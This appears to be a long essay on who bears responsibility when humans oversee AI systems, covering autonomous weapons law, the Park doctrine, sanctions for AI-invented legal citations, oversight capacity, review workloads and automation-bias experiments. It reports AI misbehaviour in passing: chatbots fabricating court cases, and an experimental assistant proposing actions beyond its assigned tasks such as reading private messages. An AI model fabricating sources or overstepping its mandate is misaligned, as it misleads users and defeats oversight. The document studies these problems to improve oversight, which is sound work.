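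The ICC has less room to do so. Its statute generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or was aware that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. In 2009 the judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba held that awareness of a mere risk is not enough. The ICC would probably acquit a commander who knew her drones might kill prisoners but hoped they would not, even if her own country could convict her.

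It is also hard to say when a deployment is reckless. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon in a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that it was his decision and his responsibility. Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in close combat but not make them. His story also shows that a person can be responsible for harm without having been reckless. He owed the wounded men an answer, but on his account all the information he had supported the order.

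A commander who deploys an approved weapon can usually say that engineers tested it, lawyers reviewed it and senior officials authorised its use. If any of them was careless, prosecutors should look at that person too, but each may have made only a small error. There may also be nothing wrong with the launch itself. The commander's mistake may be that she left the drone in the air for an hour after she received the report, which a charge that describes only the launch would not cover. Prosecutors can treat each new mission as a new decision to deploy, which works for Tuesday's killings, but an offence of failing to supervise would be more useful for a weapon that stays active for weeks.

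### American policy on human judgment

Whether a commander was careless depends partly on what her own armed forces require of her. In the United States, the main document is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive also requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

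The policy does not require a human to approve every attack. Just Security explains that the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons by how much control the operator has over identifying, tracking and engaging a target. The policy also does not define how much judgment is "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it. A flexible standard makes sense for a department that uses both missile defences and patrol drones, but it is difficult to convict anyone of failing to exercise an appropriate level of judgment if nobody has said what that level is.

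The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This is close to a definition of supervision, but it describes the system without specifying what an officer has to do with it.

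NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions and envisions future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If practice does change, officers who now answer for their decisions to approve each strike will instead monitor strikes that AI initiates, and will answer mainly for what they fail to notice or stop.

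Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise and intervene, provide adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A central repository would collect system failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. The two chambers were still negotiating a final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared.

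The repository may matter more than the phrase about ultimate responsibility. If commanders can look up earlier failures of the same weapon, a court can reasonably find that they should have known about them. Without such records, even a diligent commander may have nothing to look up. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is. But if nobody monitors a weapon in use, the fault lies first with the people who fielded it without monitoring, not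 with the officer who never received a warning.

### The corporate officer who was not powerless

American food and drug law is much stricter with supervisors. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 federal inspectors told him they had found rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In 1971 they found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and by the following year the problem had improved but not gone away. Prosecutors charged Park personally, although he did not run either warehouse. He said he had asked about the Baltimore problem and learned that the vice president there was dealing with it, and he did not believe he could have done anything more constructive.

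The jury convicted Park and the judge fined him $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he knew about the rodents or meant to break the law. The Court said that officers with this authority must look for violations and remedy them, and put measures in place to prevent them.

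The Court allowed one defence, because the law does not demand what is objectively impossible. An officer can produce evidence that she was powerless to prevent or correct the violation, and prosecutors must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that she was not. Park could not win on this defence by saying he had trusted his staff, because the Philadelphia warning had already shown him that his system for keeping warehouses clean was unreliable.

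The doctrine as the Court described it differs from vicarious liability, because an officer who was powerless to prevent a violation is not guilty, however serious the violation. Some critics regard the two as the same, since an officer may be guilty without knowing anything about the violation. The standard is harsh, and the punishment can be more severe than a $250 fine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, after their company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated.

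The Park doctrine has an advantage over command responsibility when a machine does the work. The violation in Park's case was storing food in a dirty warehouse. Nobody had to establish which employee left a door open or what he was thinking. It would have made no difference if an AI system had managed the warehouse and scheduled the pest control, because the company's president would still have had the authority to fix the problem.

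### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have already had to answer for failing to supervise AI, because chatbots sometimes invent court cases and lawyers cite them. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), a homeless man's claim against a London council, the man's barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked about them, the law centre that had instructed her dismissed the problems as "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI improperly, but the High Court in London concluded that she had either used it for her written argument, contrary to her evidence, or invented the cases deliberately. In another claim that the court heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI tools, and 18 of the claim's 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

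The court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. It decided not to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister, partly because she was so junior and there were questions about how others had supervised her and given her work. It also said that written guidance about AI was not enough. Heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical and effective measures to make sure that lawyers complied, and in future cases the court would ask whether they had done so. A senior lawyer could fail in this supervisory duty without ever seeing the false citations.

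Seven weeks later, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama distinguished more finely between supervisors. A lawyer at Butler Snow, the firm defending the state's former prison commissioner, had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions without checking them. The judge publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One was the practice group's head, whose name was on the motions and who had not checked the citations either. The judge did not sanction the firm. It had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it for research, and she found that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent what happened.

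This seems the right distinction. A firm cannot read every page that its lawyers file, so it does enough if it has sensible rules and takes them seriously. The head of the practice group had put his name to a particular document, and anyone in his position could have looked up the cases. The American Bar Association's model rules draw a similar distinction. Managers and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their staff follow professional rules, but a supervisor is responsible for another lawyer's breach only if she ordered or ratified it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage and didn't take reasonable steps to do so.

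### Knowledge, control and action

These regimes require different things of the person in charge.

| Who supervises | What she must have known | What she must have controlled | What she must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military commander (Article 28) | The crimes, or enough that she should have known of them | The forces, in practice and not only by rank | All necessary and reasonable measures within her power |
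| Civilian superior (Article 28) | The crimes, or information clearly indicating them that she consciously disregarded | Her subordinates and the activities in question | The same as a commander |
| Corporate officer (*Park*) | Nothing | Enough of the business to prevent or correct the violation | Everything short of the impossible |
| Supervising lawyer | Nothing, for the duty to have safeguards; the breach itself, to answer for a colleague's | The firm's practices or the colleague's work | Reasonable safeguards, prompt correction, and checks on anything she signs |

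The knowledge requirement is strictest where a conviction is most serious. A commander may face life in prison and the reputation of a war criminal, so it would be unjust to convict her if she did not know about the crimes because a report went to the wrong office. The injustice is smaller for a company president who pays a small fine for a dirty warehouse, although the DeCosters could reply that they were sentenced to prison. A legislature that applied the Park doctrine to deaths caused by AI would have to keep the penalties low or require proof of carelessness. Otherwise it would face Kiener's objection that a grave conviction condemns people who may have done nothing wrong.

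Control matters under every regime, and Park's defence of powerlessness is the clearest example. A claims handler whose employer tells her to watch an AI system but gives her no means of stopping it could use the same defence. Her employer could not if it chose to install the system without a stop button. Even if an organisation was powerless to prevent an accident on the day it happened, it may have been able to do so when it signed the contract, and a court should ask what it did then.

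## What an overseer must be able to know and do

The defence of powerlessness rests on the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". People have no duty to do what they cannot do, so it is unfair to blame them for failing to do it. An overseer is therefore at fault for a harm only if she could and should have done something about it.

To prevent a harm, an overseer needs an action available to her that would avert it (causal power), knowledge of the danger and of which action would help (epistemic access), and the ability to carry that action out (self-control). Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who set out these conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add a fourth, fitting intentions, because an overseer who could prevent harm but doesn't care to won't reduce risk. In their view, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible,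 and someone who meets all four is also effective. How fully she has to meet them depends on the system she oversees.

### Causal power

An overseer has causal power if she can make enough difference to the system or its effects. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button. An admissions officer using a program that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report any problem to the provider.

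Some options exist only in form, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options", and they include actions that the overseer's workplace ignores by default. For example, an admissions officer has no power over decisions if their objections go to an inbox that nobody reads. An unattractive option can still be real, such as a working stop button that may halt a whole production line.

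In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) built choices of this kind into a simulation. Participants watched videos of a delivery drone, and whenever it got into trouble they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all of them. Some participants could choose from six actions, while for others an AI system had greyed out all but one. In the last round every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible, so participants with six options had no more power over the outcome than those with one.

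Faas and colleagues also think it would be unreasonable to hold an overseer responsible if the AI system left her one suitable action and one unsuitable one. This seems too lenient, because if she could tell them apart and chose the unsuitable one, she could have saved the drone and didn't. Her responsibility depends on whether one of her options would work and whether she can recognise it.

### Knowledge

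Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide well. An overseer needs to know roughly what the system is doing, what might go wrong, and what would happen if she intervened. She doesn't need to know everything. For example, a doctor with long experience of a disease can often tell that a program has misdiagnosed it, even without knowing how the program works.

People who answer approval prompts often only appear to know what they are approving. A coding agent may ask its user for permission to run a script called "setup.py". The request looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so a user who approves it has authorised actions she hasn't seen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found such uninformative prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it analysed, and notes that they show the command but not its effect on the user's files.

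An overseer may not notice that she lacks knowledge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which people overseeing a coding agent ran only generic checks, and so felt confident while missing its hidden defects. An employer therefore can't establish that its overseers know enough by asking them.

### Self-control

An overseer has self-control if she can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through. Suppose a worker sees that a robot is about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button by reflex. Sterz and colleagues count this as a self-controlled decision, though they admit that others might call it an instinctive reaction. Their reading seems right, since people practise emergency reactions so that they won't have to deliberate. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on may react just as quickly, but she lacks knowledge of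 what she is reacting to.

An overseer can be sober, rested and at her desk and still lack self-control. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering, she isn't really able to watch it. This gives her an excuse that Uber's safety driver in Arizona did not have, because that driver chose to put on a television show. But a company that expects a person to watch an empty road for hours should also expect her to look for something else to do.

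### Intentions

An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce risks and gives due weight to the interests of the people affected. An admissions officer who overrides recommendations because they treat applicants unfairly meets this condition. A colleague who overrides just as many because it makes her feel needed does not, though she may look equally vigilant.

Employers can also give a well-meaning overseer the wrong incentives. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must check that a hiring program is fair and invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two jobs conflict. Requiring a written report after every override may also discourage an overseer from overriding doubtful outputs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable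 to stop people with bad intentions, but argues that making the work satisfying could encourage better intentions.

Failing to meet this condition does not excuse an overseer, whereas failing to meet any of the other three does. A racist overseer who overrides an admissions program whenever it ranks people of colour highly is useless as a safeguard but fully responsible for what he does. Meeting the first three conditions is also not enough to make an overseer blameworthy. A worker who has a working stop button, understands the situation fully and is thinking clearly may rightly leave a machine running because stopping it would injure more people. She is responsible for that decision but not to blame for it, because she has breached no duty.

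### Authority and time

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) distinguish authority from capacity. A person has authority over a decision if her organisation recognises her as the one who makes it, whether or not she understands it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision involves and how it might go wrong, well enough to take responsibility for it. If a decision goes ahead and nobody has both, they call the result a responsibility vacuum. Sterz and colleagues instead treat authority mainly as a source of causal power. In their view, time pressure reduces an overseer's knowledge and, in extreme cases, her power, for instance if she has only a split second to override an output.

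Authority often gives a person the power to stop a system. A hospital manager who orders her staff to suspend one, for example, can stop it only if they obey. But someone can also have the power without the authority, as a cleaner does when he can unplug a warehouse robot without permission. If the robot is about to crush someone, he should unplug it, and his lack of authority would not excuse a failure to act, but if it is only stacking boxes oddly, he can reasonably leave it alone. Authority therefore also affects how much others can expect of a person when the danger is uncertain. An employer that wants its overseers to stop a system on suspicion has to tell them that they may, and must not punish them for false alarms.

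An overseer with too little time for a single decision can't learn enough or act soon enough, so time isn't a separate condition there. Over a whole day, she may have time to check any one proposal thoroughly, but not all of them. If she misses an error that causes harm, it is fairer to ask whether she divided her time sensibly than whether she could have caught that error. She could have caught it only by neglecting other proposals, and she didn't know in advance which one would matter.

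### Ninety-six seconds each

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI system to propose changes to repeat prescriptions, and a pharmacist has to approve each change. (The figures here are invented.) She receives 300 proposals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 96 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. One proposal in a hundred would harm the patient, so she receives an average of three harmful proposals a day. If she catches half of them, she approves an average of 1.5 a day, or 330 in a year of 220 working days.

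*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives two general formulas. Let V be the number of outputs, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the reviewer's total time. The reviewer can review every output properly only if V × L ≤ C. For example, if the pharmacist needs four minutes to read a patient's record properly, 300 proposals would take her 20 hours, and she could review only 120 in eight hours. The second formula gives the number of errors that pass review as V × p × (1 − d), where p is the proportion of outputs that are wrong and d is the proportion of those that the reviewer detects.

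| Arrangement | Proposals per day | Time for each | Harmful proposals she receives | Share she catches | Harmful proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original workload | 300 | 96 seconds | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| Twice as many proposals | 600 | 48 seconds | 6 | 25% | 4.5 |
| Only as many as she can read | 120 | 240 seconds | 1.2 | 90% | 0.12 |
| Software removes some errors first | 300 | 96 seconds | 1.2 | 25% | 0.9 |

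Under the original workload, the pharmacist is not to blame for missing a drug interaction that takes four minutes to find, as long as she used her 96 seconds well. The company chose the workload and could have foreseen the harm by doing this arithmetic. She is still to blame if she approves a tenfold overdose that anyone would notice at a glance, or if she spends the afternoon on her phone. Even then, it may be impossible to say whether she would otherwise have caught a particular error, because at this speed she catches only half of the errors even when she works her best.

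If the number of proposals doubles, three times as many harmful ones pass, but fewer of them are the pharmacist's fault. She remains responsible for errors that a competent pharmacist could spot in 48 seconds. Romanchuk and Bondar make the stronger claim that beyond some threshold review stops working altogether and approval becomes a ritual. They offer no data and say that their argument depends only on whether a threshold exists, not on its value. Review surely stops working for someone with two seconds per proposal, but with more time the decline may well be gradual. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners who get fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, which are weaker on average.

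If the company gives her only 120 proposals, she catches nearly all the harmful ones. The company would then need two and a half pharmacists to handle the original 300, and they would let 0.3 harmful proposals pass each day instead of 1.5. An error that still passes is more likely to be a pharmacist's fault, because each pharmacist had time to find it. Better working conditions therefore make patients safer and make it fairer to blame an overseer.

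In the last row of the table, the company adds software that removes some errors before the pharmacist sees them and puts a green tick beside the remaining proposals. This case is harder to judge because she catches a smaller share of the errors, yet fewer patients come to harm than under the original workload. Romanchuk and Bondar warn that reviewers who are short of time will rely on signals such as the tick instead of reading the record, so automated checks can leave them understanding less of what they approve. The company may be right to install the software, but it should then stop treating her signature as the main safeguard. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions, or for the system, which fits this case well.

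The company may not notice if her reviews get worse, because it sees only the errors she catches. Under the original workload, she catches 1.5 a day. If she tires and catches only a quarter of the errors, the company sees 0.75 a day and may conclude that the AI system has improved. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends planting known errors among the real proposals and counting how many the overseers catch. It also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. Above this limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less urgent agents or add reviewers.

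The approval records can't show how carefully anyone checked. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup whose engineers' accounts gave a median of 6.5 approvals per reviewer per day, far fewer than the pharmacist's 300. One engineer left the line-by-line reading to AI agents, checked their findings and then decided, but the platform recorded only an approval. An engineer who works this way can catch the agents' false alarms but may miss whatever the agents missed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes also looking at how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject what they see. If approval is a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than the company claims in its policy.

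### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons produced a broader standard, "meaningful human control". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains that the standard includes the word "meaningful" because involving a person does not guarantee that she can do anything useful, especially if the system is much faster than she is. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) turned the phrase into two requirements. It adapted them from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

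The first requirement is tracking. A system tracks human reasons if it responds to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, and would behave differently if either changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies perfectly in photographs. It was detecting the snow behind the wolves, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that identified enemy tanks by the cloudy skies in its training pictures would give the right answers for the wrong reason, and would make mistakes when the weather changed.

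Tracking doesn't require a person to approve every action. A car that can't cope with cyclists may meet the tracking requirement on a road closed to cyclists. Meeting the requirement doesn't make a system's conduct good, because a weapon that carries out a commander's unlawful plan tracks her reasons. Anyone applying the requirement first has to decide whose reasons matter. For a self-driving car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give priority to the traffic rules that society has adopted over an individual driver's interpretation of them.

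The second requirement is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. Nobody meets both parts of the requirement, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. That conclusion may not follow. If a commander skipped the training, she was in a position to understand the weapon, and if nobody offered it to her, whoever sent her into battle without it may be at fault.

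Tracing requires only one suitable person, so satisfying it doesn't show that the overseer is responsible. If the pharmacy chain's technical director understands the prescription system very well and accepts responsibility for it, the system could satisfy tracing even if the pharmacist barely had time to read the patients' names. A company can therefore truthfully claim meaningful human control over a system without showing that the employee who signs the approvals should take the blame.

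### Taking a job one cannot do

Moral philosophers trace responsibility back to choices made before the harm. Otherwise, an overseer could escape blame by turning up drunk and so failing to meet the capacity conditions. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. He would not be responsible if somebody had secretly drugged his tea.

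Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before he flies, he should check, or have someone check for him, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he doesn't check and later finds that he can't override the system, he may be responsible for the collision even though he was helpless when it happened. If he checked properly and the fault lay with an engineer or inspector, responsibility traces back to that person. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

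By the same reasoning, an overseer should find out whether she can do the job before she accepts it. Suppose the pharmacist knew that each proposal needed four minutes and that she would have 96 seconds, but took the job and said nothing. Her inability to do the job is partly self-inflicted, but unlike the drunk driver, she did not throw away an ability she could have kept, because no effort could have given her the twelve extra hours a day she needed. Her fault is that she lets patients and their doctors believe a pharmacist has checked each change properly. She is to blame for that deception and shares the blame for harm that speaking up would have prevented, but it would be wrong to treat her as if she had read each harmful proposal and approved it.

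If she warns the company in writing and refuses to approve anything she hasn't checked, she has corrected the false impression and there is little left to blame her for. If she warns it but goes on signing, the warning gives her an excuse to her employer but hardly to the patients, who never saw it. Needing the wages can mitigate her fault, as it can for the claims handler whose employer threatens her job. If the workload was reasonable when she started and doubled a year later, she did nothing wrong by accepting the job, but she acquired a duty to object once she saw that she could no longer do it.

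The company that gave the overseer too little time to review proposals is at fault, whatever she agreed to. It controlled the workload, could work out the consequences and was free to hire more staff. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a well-known case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain because he created the choice. An employer who makes an overseer either approve proposals unread or miss her targets creates a similar choice, although she can resign.

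Baum and colleagues hold that a deployer has its own duty to assign a competent overseer, and that an organisation should treat the overseer's need for time and attention as non-negotiable. The pharmacist and the company can therefore both be fully at fault. The company is no less to blame for the workload it chose because she stayed silent, and that workload doesn't excuse her for misleading the patients.

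### What blame and answerability require

Blame requires more of these capacities than strict answerability does.

| Condition | To blame her for the harm | To make her strictly answerable for it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She could have prevented the harm, or is at fault for being unable to | She contributed to the harm and had an earlier chance to take precautions |
| Knowledge | She knew of the danger and how to avert it, or should have known | She could know what kind of harm she had to guard against |
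| Self-control | She had it, or is at fault for losing it | She had it when she could have taken precautions |
| Fitting intentions | Not required | Not required |
| Fault | Required | Not required |

Suppose the pharmacist took the job in good faith, used her 96 seconds well and still approved a change that put a patient in hospital. She is not to blame, but on Kiener's account she is answerable. Her approval contributed to the harm, protecting patients was her job, and she could take precautions such as reading the riskiest proposals first. She might answer by telling the patient how long she had, what she looked at in that time and when she warned the company about the workload. Her answer gives the patient good reason to question the company next.

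To give this answer, the overseer needs a record of what she saw when she approved the change, which none of Sterz and colleagues' conditions covers. She approved 300 changes that day and probably can't remember this one. Baum and colleagues hold that a person is still owed an answer even when nobody can reconstruct an AI agent's reasoning, and the same should be true when an overseer can't reconstruct her own. The company should therefore record what she saw and how long she had to look at it. If it kept only a tick beside her name, the company has made a proper answer impossible and owes the patient an explanation for that too.

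## How well overseers perform and how they are blamed

The pharmacist's detection rates were illustrative, but psychologists have measured for decades how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Their results matter for responsibility as well as safety. If most competent people miss a kind of error, an overseer who misses it probably isn't careless, and the organisation that relied on her could have known she might miss it.

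### Automation bias and vigilance

An overseer who accepts a wrong answer may be showing automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. She may also miss a problem because she has stopped paying attention. Psychologists call this a loss of vigilance, and it is common when people watch for something that rarely happens.

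Research on vigilance began with radar operators. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but then expect a human operator to take over when the automation fails, even though the operator now gets little practice.

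The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) credits Kathleen Mosier with introducing it. In 1999, Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students performed simulated flight tasks. Some students had a computer aid that alerted them to important events. They noticed 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid noticed 97%.

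Experts are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologist who deferred to an AI system and missed a tumour therefore made a common mistake, which counts against calling him unusually careless but doesn't settle whether he should have ordered the biopsy.

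### Doctors, programmers and people approving agents

Training does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from the chatbot GPT-4o. Half the doctors received its real suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

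Doctors given the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given the altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered the second group's score by about 28 points on the other three. The effect on doctors who read the errors may have been larger, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show that the doctors would have done better without it. A system that was wrong in half of all cases would also probably not stay in use for long.

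Programmers face a similar problem when an AI agent writes their code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that an automatic check detected in two others, and contained an error that the check did not detect in the last two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They could read the code, test it themselves or question the agent, and unlike the pharmacist, they had no fixed workload.

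Participants found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Those who resolved an error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that someone who uses agents every day is good at checking them.

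Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a task with a hidden error came directly after one with an obvious error, participants fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But the drop fits what regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues in interviews. One said of an AI system that is working well, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

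Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people supervise an agent that asks permission in plain language, which might be easier than checking code. The 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks the user had set and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

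The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 unrequested ones, or 40%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. For another 44 participants, a model let some harmless actions through and left only ten for them to decide, including all seven unrequested ones. They allowed 46% of the unrequested actions, so fewer interruptions did not make them noticeably stricter. A third group set standing rules before the day began and blocked even fewer unrequested actions, mostly because they had set the assistant to ask them and then said yes.

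It is not clear how many of these approvals were mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people who had to approve every action let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have thought helpful. They allowed 32% of the other unrequested actions. They also had nothing to lose, because the messages and money were imaginary. But the prompts described each action clearly, so someone who approved one knew roughly what she was allowing. She would have a weaker excuse than a programmer who approved a script called "setup.py" without being able to see what it did.

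People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. The rate of automation bias, defined as changing an initial answer to follow incorrect AI advice, was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. An employer that tells its overseers to distrust the system may therefore reduce automation bias but lead them to reject more correct advice.

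Overseers' performance also depends on how much effort a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, and those who liked AI also corrected fewer errors. A company can make correction easier without changing its staff, but it may find it harder to help people choose the right correction. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a web browser. The method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected how well they corrected them.

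Most of these studies put people in artificial situations for about an hour, a weakness of the field that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out. Real overseers know their work better and have more at stake. But they also do it for months, see far fewer errors and have other tasks, all of which could make them worse at catching errors. The experiments can't give a detection rate for a particular workplace, but they show that deployers have no good reason to assume that a person assigned to look for a system's errors will catch most of them.

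### The drone with one option

A company can have software remove bad options instead of relying on an overseer to notice them. But the overseer may then have too little choice to be responsible for what happens. Faas and colleagues designed their drone experiment to study this problem. They recruited 280 people online, gave each ten rounds, and analysed the results of 274.

Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one selectable action. The AI system was simulated, and it never greyed out the correct action in the first nine rounds. The last round had no correct action. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

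Participants with only one selectable action chose correctly more often in the first nine rounds, and decided faster, than those with more options. They also felt less responsible for the final crash and believed less strongly that they had caused it or could have foreseen it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ in accuracy or in how responsible they felt. All groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly. The abstract reports the same for the AI system's responsibility, but the results show a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

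Removing all but one option made the drone safer but made the overseer feel less responsible. Leaving her two options preserved her sense of responsibility but did not make the drone safer. A company that employs overseers partly so that someone will be responsible may therefore have to give up some safety. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require a human overseer at all when the safest design leaves her with nothing to decide.

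The gain in accuracy among participants with one option mostly reflects the system's accuracy, because they only had to press the button that the system, which was always right, had chosen for them. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six, even though a guess between two is more likely to be right. The most likely explanation is that the system removed options that few people would have chosen anyway. That would also explain why removing them did not reduce anyone's sense of responsibility.

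In the final round, nobody could have saved the drone, yet participants with several useless options felt more responsible than those with one. This suggests that people's sense of responsibility is a poor guide to whether they are responsible. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers plausible choices that make no difference, and they might then blame themselves for accidents they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn designers against offering such false choices.

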